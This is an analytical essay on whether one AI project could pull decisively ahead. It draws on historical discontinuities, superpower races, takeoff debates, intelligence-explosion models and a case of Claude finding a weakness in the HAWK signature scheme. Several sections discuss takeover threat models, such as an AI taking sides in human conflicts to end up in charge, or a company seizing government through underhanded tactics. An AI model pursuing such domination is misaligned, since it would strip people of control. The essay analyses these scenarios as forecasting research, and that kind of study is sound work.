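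To size a jump, they worked out how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new level and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

$$J = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t,$$

where $x_0$ is the previous figure, $x_1$ the new one, $r$ the earlier progress per year and $t$ the years between the two figures. In the researchers' own example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The old trend would have needed 100 years to add those 200 units, so the jump is 95 years. For a trend that grows exponentially, the same sum works on logarithms.

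The study recorded every jump of more than ten years' progress and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. It also assessed whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend, because a jump in a patchy record may only be noise. It found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, caused by 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and clear.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of that kind. In a response to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a member of AI Impacts explained that the 32% applies only to strong candidates, which the group had picked from a longer list of suggestions. The rate for technology in general must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

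Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought. She expected further work to change many details, but would have been surprised if her list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

### Who was behind the ten clearest jumps

The last column of this table is a rough sorting of the ten events by who ran the project, which neither AI Impacts nor Grace provided. It is based on Grace's descriptions where she gives them and on well-known history elsewhere.

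| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | State |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Firm |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Firm, with naval ships |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 | Firm |
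| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | State |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Two airmen, in a firm's bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | State (a public port authority) |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | State |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | State |
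| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 | University research groups |

By this count, states ran five of the projects, firms three and small research groups one. The transatlantic flight could go in either of two columns, because John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew alone but Vickers, a large arms firm, built their aeroplane.

The list somewhat underrepresents small groups. AI Impacts mostly measured features such as height, size and span, and building the world's tallest structure takes a lot of money and labour. It had no trend for codebreaking or mathematics. The Wrights are also missing, because the airspeed record starts with them in 1903.

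Sorting cases by organisation also hides how much one person could matter inside a large project. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable, put in his own money, and kept founding companies after others had lost interest. Grace thought Field might have brought the cable forward by years. The ship *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. But both men needed other people's capital.

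The discovery of high-temperature superconductors is the best example of a small-group success. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold, and physicists understood their theory to rule out anything that worked above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two researchers at IBM, found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature. The next year, physicists at universities in Houston and Huntsville, Alabama, found a related one that worked above 90 kelvin. The advance depended on an idea about which materials to try. Trying one was cheap, so others could do it too, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

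### Sudden records from steady progress

Aeroplanes had improved fairly steadily since 1903, but the 1919 flight looks like a leap of 351 years because the record counted only craft that could cross the Atlantic. The Wrights' first machine could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes extended their lead in speed as their range grew, and when one could finally fly 1,600 miles without landing, sixteen years of improvement entered the record at once. Many makers had contributed to that improvement, and spending during the First World War funded much of the work.

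Missiles produced a jump in the same way. A ballistic missile has to travel very fast to reach another continent, so the first one to do so was bound to be faster than any aeroplane. Grace pointed out that someone who watched rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the jump.

Some of the jumps were also of little use. The first Atlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Brunel's *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, but more because there was little demand for one than because Brunel knew something other shipbuilders didn't.

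Jumps were more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Pushing one feature to an extreme is easier than making a product better overall, but a project that wanted to dominate its rivals would need the overall improvement.

The two AI trends in the study were smooth. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that easily beat its rivals in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though the contest had been running for just two years, too short a time to establish much of a trend. Chess programs' ratings had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. But ten years is a demanding standard in a fast-moving field. The study would not have counted a chess program that was three years ahead of all others, even though that would be a very comfortable lead.

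Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress, though not necessarily by the group that made the advance.

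### Races between the superpowers

A large jump over past technology doesn't always bring a large lead over rivals. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in earlier explosives, but the Soviet Union had them four years after the United States did. A project can also build a large lead without a sudden jump by progressing faster than its rivals for a while, as Grace's guide to Bostrom's book explains.

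Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, collected the gaps in six technologies that both superpowers cared about for military or symbolic reasons:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
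| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Some of these entries depend on definitions. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb doesn't match the dates beside it, but it would match a Soviet date of November 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one. The table lists the United States as first with the intercontinental missile, whereas AI Impacts credits the Soviet Union with a successful test in August 1957. Bostrom presumably counted only missiles ready for use.

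Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. In three of the six cases the gap was four months or less, and in the other three it was three years or more. In the three cases with short gaps, both countries were building large rockets, so the loser was already nearly finished when the winner succeeded. The Soviet Union had much further to go when the first atomic bomb exploded, because it still had to build the factories.

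All six were contests between two states that spent heavily and feared each other, which should make the gaps shorter than usual. A lead can last far longer when rivals don't try to catch up or can't find out how. China kept silk-making to itself for well over two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thinks such gaps have narrowed over the centuries as knowledge has spread faster.

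Even a long lead in a powerful technology did not bring domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, but as late as 1948 it had fewer than 100 of them and only fairly slow bombers to carry them. Production limited what the country could do with its lead, as it later limited the South African programme.

### How rivals find out

The best-known figures for ordinary companies come from a survey of 100 American firms that the economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1985. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They usually learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a firm needs three years to develop a product, its rivals will tend to hear of the project before it is half finished. By comparison, the Wrights' lead was not unusually short, since it lasted about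 two years once others could watch them fly.

However, it is possible to know how something works without being able to make it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the Soviet atomic spies as an example. Mansfield's figures measure when information got out, and a competitor then had to act on it. They are also averages, so they allow for an occasional secret like IBM's, which lasted sixteen years.

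People are probably the most important route by which knowledge reaches competitors. An engineer who changes employers takes knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. Laws and contracts slow this but seldom stop it. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but according to Kokotajlo, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Bostrom argued that an AI system doing its own research would largely close this route because it would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

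Suppliers spread knowledge between competitors even when no one breaches confidentiality. A firm that develops a better part for one customer usually wants to sell it to the others, and it learns from each customer what the next one will need. Most leading AI developers buy chips from the same few companies, so an improvement in chips helps all of them.

A rival can also buy the product and take it apart. With an AI model, the rival usually asks it many questions and trains another model on the answers. A company can avoid this only by keeping the model to itself and giving up the income from selling it.

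Finally, followers benefit just from knowing that something can be done. Their researchers can stop arguing about whether to try, and their managers can justify the spending. OpenAI's o1 helped DeepSeek in this way. Bostrom adds that fear of falling behind makes followers try harder. But he doubts that even perfect information would close the gap completely, since a project that has spent years on one approach may need many months to switch to another.

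### The gaps between AI developers in late 2026

The public leads that top AI companies hold over one another are now shorter than almost any in the historical data. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, ranks them on an index that combines many benchmarks. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported that Google's model had taken first place on 28 October. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), published on 17 November, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Google had held first place for less than three weeks. A day later another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third.

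These changes at the top show that three companies are close together, but a ranking doesn't show how close, since a model can lose first place by a fraction of a point or by a wide margin. A more useful measure would be how long each company took to reach a score the leader had already reached.

The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. The gap varies too much between tests for a much more precise estimate. American downloadable models are not closing it. On Amazon's own coding test, its new downloadable model Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

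Falling costs help followers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, matching a score six months later costs about $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 28%, of what it cost the leader. Some scores get cheaper much faster. The cost of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. These figures cover only the cost of running a model, and a company that wants to catch up also has to pay to develop one.

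### Models that outsiders can't test

Public comparisons may understate the lead, because companies hold back some of their strongest models. They may want more time for safety tests, lack the chips to serve millions of customers, or prefer not to give rivals something to copy. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it ranked first. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly in alignment tests. An unreleased model can still help its developer's researchers if the company trusts it enough to use it.

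The gap between two companies' release dates differs from the real lead only when one company holds its model back for longer than the other, but outsiders rarely know how long either waited. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a rival finishes an equally good one in October and releases it at once. The public gap is three months, but the real one is nine. If the rival also waits six months, the public gap is correct. If only the rival waits, the public gap is too long.

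### When the leader's research speeds up

A more basic limitation of the historical gaps as a guide to self-improving AI is that people did the research on both sides, in all of Bostrom's races and at all of Mansfield's firms. The leader's invention did not make its next one come much faster. The atomic bomb, for example, sped up the design of the hydrogen bomb only through what its designers had learned.

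Kokotajlo argued in an essay that if AI made research 10 or 100 times faster, leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they would still depend on people changing jobs and stealing documents. He later decided that the essay's main argument was flawed because of how leads shrink when everyone speeds up, but the point about leaks doesn't depend on that argument. If rivals still needed a year to learn how a new method worked, and the leader's research was running ten times faster than before, the leader would make ten years' worth of progress at the old pace during that year. The method would be badly out of date by the time rivals learned it. But a thief who copied the leader's newest model would get the results of all ten years at once.

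## Theoretical arguments that one AI project could pull ahead

In the historical races, the leader's invention did little to speed up its next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and dangers of AI, began arguing in 2008 that AI would speed up the leader's next advance, and that a single project could therefore leave the rest of the world behind. He made the case in a long blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Nick Bostrom made a more conditional case in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

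### A mind that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky expected that an AI would eventually be able to improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and within weeks or even hours it would be far more capable than anything else. He had two other reasons to expect a single project to pull ahead. He believed that algorithms mattered much more than hardware, and guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, so a small team wouldn't need much money. He also thought AI projects had such different designs that an improvement to one would be useless to the others.

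Neither reason has held up well. The leading developers spend heavily on hardware, and nearly all of them build on the same basic design, the transformer, so what works for one often works for the rest. Hanson also made some poor judgments. He saw promise in Cyc, a database of facts that people typed in by hand, and thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive first than human-level AI written by programmers.

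Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on either belief. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of several of these debates, recounts his answer to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace after machines became superintelligent. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds that ran a million times as fast as a human's. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death would take them about 21 hours. He asked why they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. The old pace reflected how fast people think, so we can't infer much from it about what faster minds could do.

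This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that simply extends a historical trend, since people did the research behind every such trend. But thinking is only part of research. Lockheed's engineers had to wait for usable titanium, and minds a million times as fast would have spent nearly all their time waiting.

Paul Christiano, who took over Hanson's side of the argument, replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Many projects will use the mediocre AI, so the whole world will already be advancing quickly when the great one arrives. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it doubled within one. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

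Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for skill at technology, so it could easily leave a large improvement unused. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they would be unlikely to miss a simple change that made their product ten times better.

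Yudkowsky also cited the Wright brothers, who succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly at all, not by giving a failed one four times the wingspan. But they got there through a kite and three gliders, and they did not keep their lead. The summary calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with the comparison that suits it. More historical cases would not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about which cases AI resembles.

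### Many small innovations or a few large ones

In 2017 Hanson restated what a local takeoff would require. A team that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources must become better than everyone else combined, including the other AI teams, either at innovation or at stealing resources while protecting its own. It must do this even as the others keep innovating and guarding against theft.

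Hanson finds this implausible because innovations are numerous and mostly small. He accepts in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that progress in a narrow technology is often lumpy, but argues that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes". General mental ability is a very wide scope, so he would be surprised if one insight transformed all of it at once.

Luck can give one project a bigger lead when progress comes from a few big discoveries than when it comes from many small ones. For a rough estimate, suppose ten equally good projects each find an average of 100 small improvements a year, with the exact number depending on luck. After a year the luckiest will have found about 115, which puts it about eight weeks ahead of the average. If the same progress comes from an average of one big discovery a year, the luckiest will typically have made two or three, which puts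 it one to two years ahead.

The history of technology mostly supports Hanson, since sudden jumps were much more common in single features than in whole products. One exception is Rejewski's discovery that he could ignore Enigma's plugboard, which suddenly made a whole problem solvable, though the problem was narrow, as Hanson would expect. We can't tell from history whether making an AI more intelligent is one narrow problem or thousands of separate ones.

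Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement changes how small innovations add up. Building the U-2 gave Lockheed's engineers experience, but it didn't make their brains work better. An AI that became 1% better at research a hundred times would, without any great insight, become 2.7 times as good at it.

But this explains only why progress would be fast. If ten projects did the same, all would be 2.7 times as good and none would be ahead. Yudkowsky also needed a reason for the gains to stay within one project. His original reason, that different projects' designs would be incompatible, no longer applies.

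### How Bostrom's front-runner gets away

Bostrom's reason, in Grace's summary, was that a faster takeoff leaves a bigger gap between the first project and the second. Suppose the second is three months behind. If the takeoff lasts three weeks, the first project finishes more than two months before the second begins. If it lasts ten years, the two go through nearly all of it together. Even when the takeoffs overlap, the second project could be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence, provided that progress keeps accelerating.

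The historical gaps lasted from a few months to a few years, but there is no measured takeoff length to compare them with, because no AI takeoff has happened.

Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Grace objected that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the outside world, which is presumably improving about as fast. A project therefore can't rely on self-improvement to build a lead at that stage and must already have one.

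Bostrom also thought that governments might step in. If large powers saw an intelligence explosion coming, they would want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. They could easily watch a very large project, but might never find a small one that had been secret from the start. A small project would be harder to keep secret if it needed a great deal of compute, because its data centres would be hard to hide.

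### The arithmetic of scale

Christiano's figure of a 10,000-fold gain in productivity comes from comparing budgets. World output was roughly $80 trillion when he wrote in 2014. If a team with a billion dollars became 10,000 times as productive, it would do $10 trillion worth of work, about an eighth of world output, which he called a "modest fraction". With a 1,000-fold gain, it would do $1 trillion worth, still less than the world's military spending.

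The required gain shrinks as the budget grows. A project that spent $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano's objection is therefore much stronger against the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky had in mind than against today's largest AI companies. The objection also explains why the famous small teams are weak precedents. The Wrights got far more from each dollar than Langley did, but they only had to outdo a few other aeroplane builders.

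A reader of Grace's guide objected that a project could dominate without producing half of everything, for instance by being good at theft. Christiano doubted this because he thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He worried more about a sudden change in what is valuable. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if the one thing it owned, such as the ability to do AI research, abruptly became worth more than everything else. He thought this was unlikely because other people would probably see the change coming.

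Another reader pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated a state of millions. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, thought the allies strengthened the comparison, since an AI could also take sides in human conflicts and end up in charge. The conquests show that a small group can take control of a society without outproducing it, but not that it can win a research race, because the Spaniards already had their advantage when they arrived.

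### Hoarded ideas

In 2019 Kokotajlo proposed a way for one project to get far ahead without outproducing the rest of the world. He treated research as the discovery of ideas, which the finder can either publish or hoard. The leading project can use its own hoard and everything that others publish, so it has more ideas than any single rival, even though its rivals together discover many more. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones, so the leader's advantage grows.

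He thought a great power that had got 30 years ahead of everyone else at some point since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. For example, the best navies of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because one iron-hulled steamship could defeat a whole fleet of older ships. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common.

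In the naval example, nobody got 30 years ahead because rivals caught up quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a more powerful one the next year.

Some months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in his own argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has hoarded 300 ideas. If its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If progress speeds up and they gain 1,000 a year, they need only 0.3 years, or less than four months.

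The shorter lead could still be enough, because the lead needed for domination shrinks by the same factor. If domination requires a lead of 3,000 ideas, that is 30 years at 100 ideas a year, but only three years at 1,000 a year. The project is only 300 ideas ahead, so it is 2,700 short at either rate.

A project gets closer to pulling ahead only if it adds to its hoard of ideas faster than its rivals gain ideas, so the result depends on how much of all progress it makes itself. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project hoards all its ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind behind both cars provides most of their acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead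 in seconds shrinks a lot.

The effect of the leader's share is easy to calculate if the leader keeps all its discoveries and everyone else publishes theirs. Let $s$ be the leader's share of new ideas. For every $1-s$ ideas its rivals gain, the leader adds $s$ to its hoard, so each year lengthens its lead by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\ \text{years}.$$

With a 10% share, the project would need 24 years to increase its lead from 0.3 years back to three years. It would need about six years with a 30% share and less than three years with a 50% share. Leaks would make all of these times longer.

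Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. By this calculation, that guess is optimistic unless the company's share keeps growing or a shorter lead is enough. A shorter lead might be enough if the project needs to be overwhelming in only one ability, such as breaking into computers, or if armies and governments can't adapt any faster than they do now. Kokotajlo accepted the last point but wasn't sure it would outweigh the shrinking lead.

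Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a small entity can gain control of a large one, and that he had been imagining a company that took over the US government through lobbying and underhanded tactics rather than by fighting it.

### When better software does the research

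So far we have assumed that the leader's share of progress is fixed. Self-improvement could raise it if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research more than anyone else's. Economists and AI researchers have recently tried to work out how strong that feedback could be.

A typical model appears in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The model holds the amount of compute fixed and starts from the point where AI does all AI research. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, which makes the software more efficient still. But new ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

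A single number, $r$, describes the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one, but twice as large a workforce does it. Its duration, compared with the last one, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.89 of the time. If $r$ is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as a recent estimate for training efficiency, the eleventh would take about six weeks when $r$ is 1.2 and more than seven years when it is 0.7.

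The outcome therefore depends on whether $r$ is above or below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate of $r$ and collects earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). The last column of the table applies the formula above.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of $r$ | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
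|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also judged the evidence inconclusive.

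The data behind these numbers are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress they credit to better software may have come from more compute, which would make the estimates too high. The transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

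Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and calculated that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Their average puts $\lambda$, the effect of adding researchers, at 1.40, which means that doubling the workforce would more than double the rate of progress. The standard model doesn't allow $\lambda$ above 1, and coordination problems would push it below 1. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

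### Quantity and quality of researchers

Tadepalli has a more basic objection, which is that these models treat a better researcher as equal to some number of worse ones. If that were so, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The history of codebreaking suggests that Tadepalli is right to be suspicious. France had the stolen Enigma keys before Poland did but lacked Rejewski, and more clerks in Paris seem unlikely to have made up for his absence.

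Tadepalli separates progress in efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the research tasks it has already mastered, from progress in capability, which determines what share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without getting more work done. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

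Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns on research, with 1 as the threshold. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The second is close to the threshold because efficiency has been growing only slightly faster than the number of researchers at the leading laboratories. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about one input, the growth of efficiency, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

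Ord points out that the models also leave out how long each round of self-improvement takes. In the simple equations, growth becomes infinite at a definite date when $r$ is above 1. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If each generation always takes three months, for example because of training runs, progress can still be extremely fast, but a rival three months behind is never more than one generation behind.

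### Whether experiments run out of compute

All these estimates assume that AI research is limited by a shortage of thinking, and the models behind them hold the number of chips fixed. But research also needs experiments, which use compute, so even a million brilliant AI researchers might end up waiting for time in a few data centres.

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a formula such as

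$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $Y$ is research output, $L$ is thinking and $C$ is compute. The number $\rho$ is negative if the two can't easily replace each other. Set $L$ and $C$ to 1 at the start, take $\rho = -0.2$, and then let $L$ grow without limit. The first term disappears and $Y$ approaches $(1/2)^{-5} = 32$. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure. With this value of $\rho$, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast, and no faster. That is a real ceiling, but a year's progress in twelve days would still seem like an explosion to most people.

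If $\rho$ is far more negative, the ceiling falls almost to the present rate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily thinking replaces compute at leading AI companies. Thinking replaces compute easily in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

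The two models rest on different assumptions about how companies use more efficient software. If an experiment now needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. But companies also use better software to train more powerful models, and if only experiments near that scale are informative, the experiments must grow too, which cancels the gain. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill think the way to settle the question is to run experiments on AI research itself, because the existing data are less reliable than most people in the debate realise.

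Historical cases show that small experiments sometimes predict full-scale results and sometimes don't, but they can't settle which is true of AI research. The Wrights got most of their data from a wind tunnel, a small experiment that predicted results at full size. Langley's models flew well, but he learned very little from them about the full-sized machine. If AI research is more like Langley's problem, having the most compute will matter more than having the best ideas.

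### From fast progress to a lead

Even if $r$ is above 1, all the leading projects might speed up together. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with $r$ at 1.2 and software efficiency first doubling in 4.5 months, and the second project starts 4.5 months after the first. When the second starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's. After about three years and 20 doublings, the leader's software is roughly 85 times as efficient as the follower's. As with Kokotajlo's cars, the lead in time is still the same, at 4.5 months.

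By Christiano's arithmetic, an 85-fold gain would nearly be enough for a project that spent $100 billion to dominate, if the gain applied to everything the project did and the rest of the world stood still. Neither condition is likely to hold. The example also assumes that nothing leaks for three years and that the leader starts 4.5 months ahead, much longer than the top developers' public leads in late 2026.

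### Leads that the economy makes permanent

An AI system might also keep its owner ahead by making money. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap can widen the others. Better AI gets more use, which generates data to improve the AI and income to buy more hardware. But knowledge also spreads to the follower, which narrows the gaps.

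The outcome depends on whether feedback widens the gap faster than the spread of knowledge narrows it. If feedback alone would widen the gap by 30% a year and the spread of knowledge alone would narrow it by 20%, the leader pulls away, but if the two figures are reversed, the head start fades. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both outcomes. In some, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, and this could happen without an intelligence explosion. He also found that a follower who acts early has a much better chance than one who waits, especially if the leader's advantage comes from use and investment. Once an intelligence explosion is driving the gap, the follower can do little about it.

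Sytsma's competitors are whole economies, such as blocs of countries, so his results don't apply directly to a company, let alone a small team. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it. Two historical cases offer some support for the feedback from use. WhatsApp's users attracted more users, and the Wrights stopped improving their aeroplane when they stopped flying it. But WhatsApp kept its lead as part of a much larger company, and neither case involved a product that could do its owner's research.

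Sytsma's route to a lasting lead also conflicts with Kokotajlo's, because a project that keeps its ideas to itself gives up income and data from customers.

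## Observations of AI doing research, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2026, AI was doing part of the work in several sciences, and in cryptography and mathematics one person with a model could get results that a whole field had missed. No developer had yet reached the point where AI does all AI research, which is where economic models of self-improvement usually start.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the digital signatures now in use. In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers to propose replacements, and one proposal was HAWK. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

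HAWK had survived two years of expert review when a researcher at Anthropic tried the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures HAWK relies on. Several copies of the model read the published work, tested ideas with mathematical software and wrote a program to check the result from start to finish. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the copies on how to keep track of ideas. After about 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, they had an attack that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

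Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put it into use. But restoring the lost security would have required doubling the key size, which would have cancelled many of HAWK's advantages. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

Comparing 60 hours with two years is a little unfair, because the two years are calendar time and nobody knows how many hours the reviewers spent on HAWK between their other jobs. Earlier researchers had also shown where to look, by proving that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack. Small human teams have had similar successes. In 2022 two mathematicians in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke another NIST candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. But they were specialists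 in the relevant mathematics, while the Anthropic researcher could leave that part to the model.

The $100,000 excludes the researcher's pay and the cost of developing Claude, much as DeepSeek's $6 million excluded its earlier research. Anthropic also lists several smaller results on other ciphers but doesn't say how many ciphers Claude attacked without success, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

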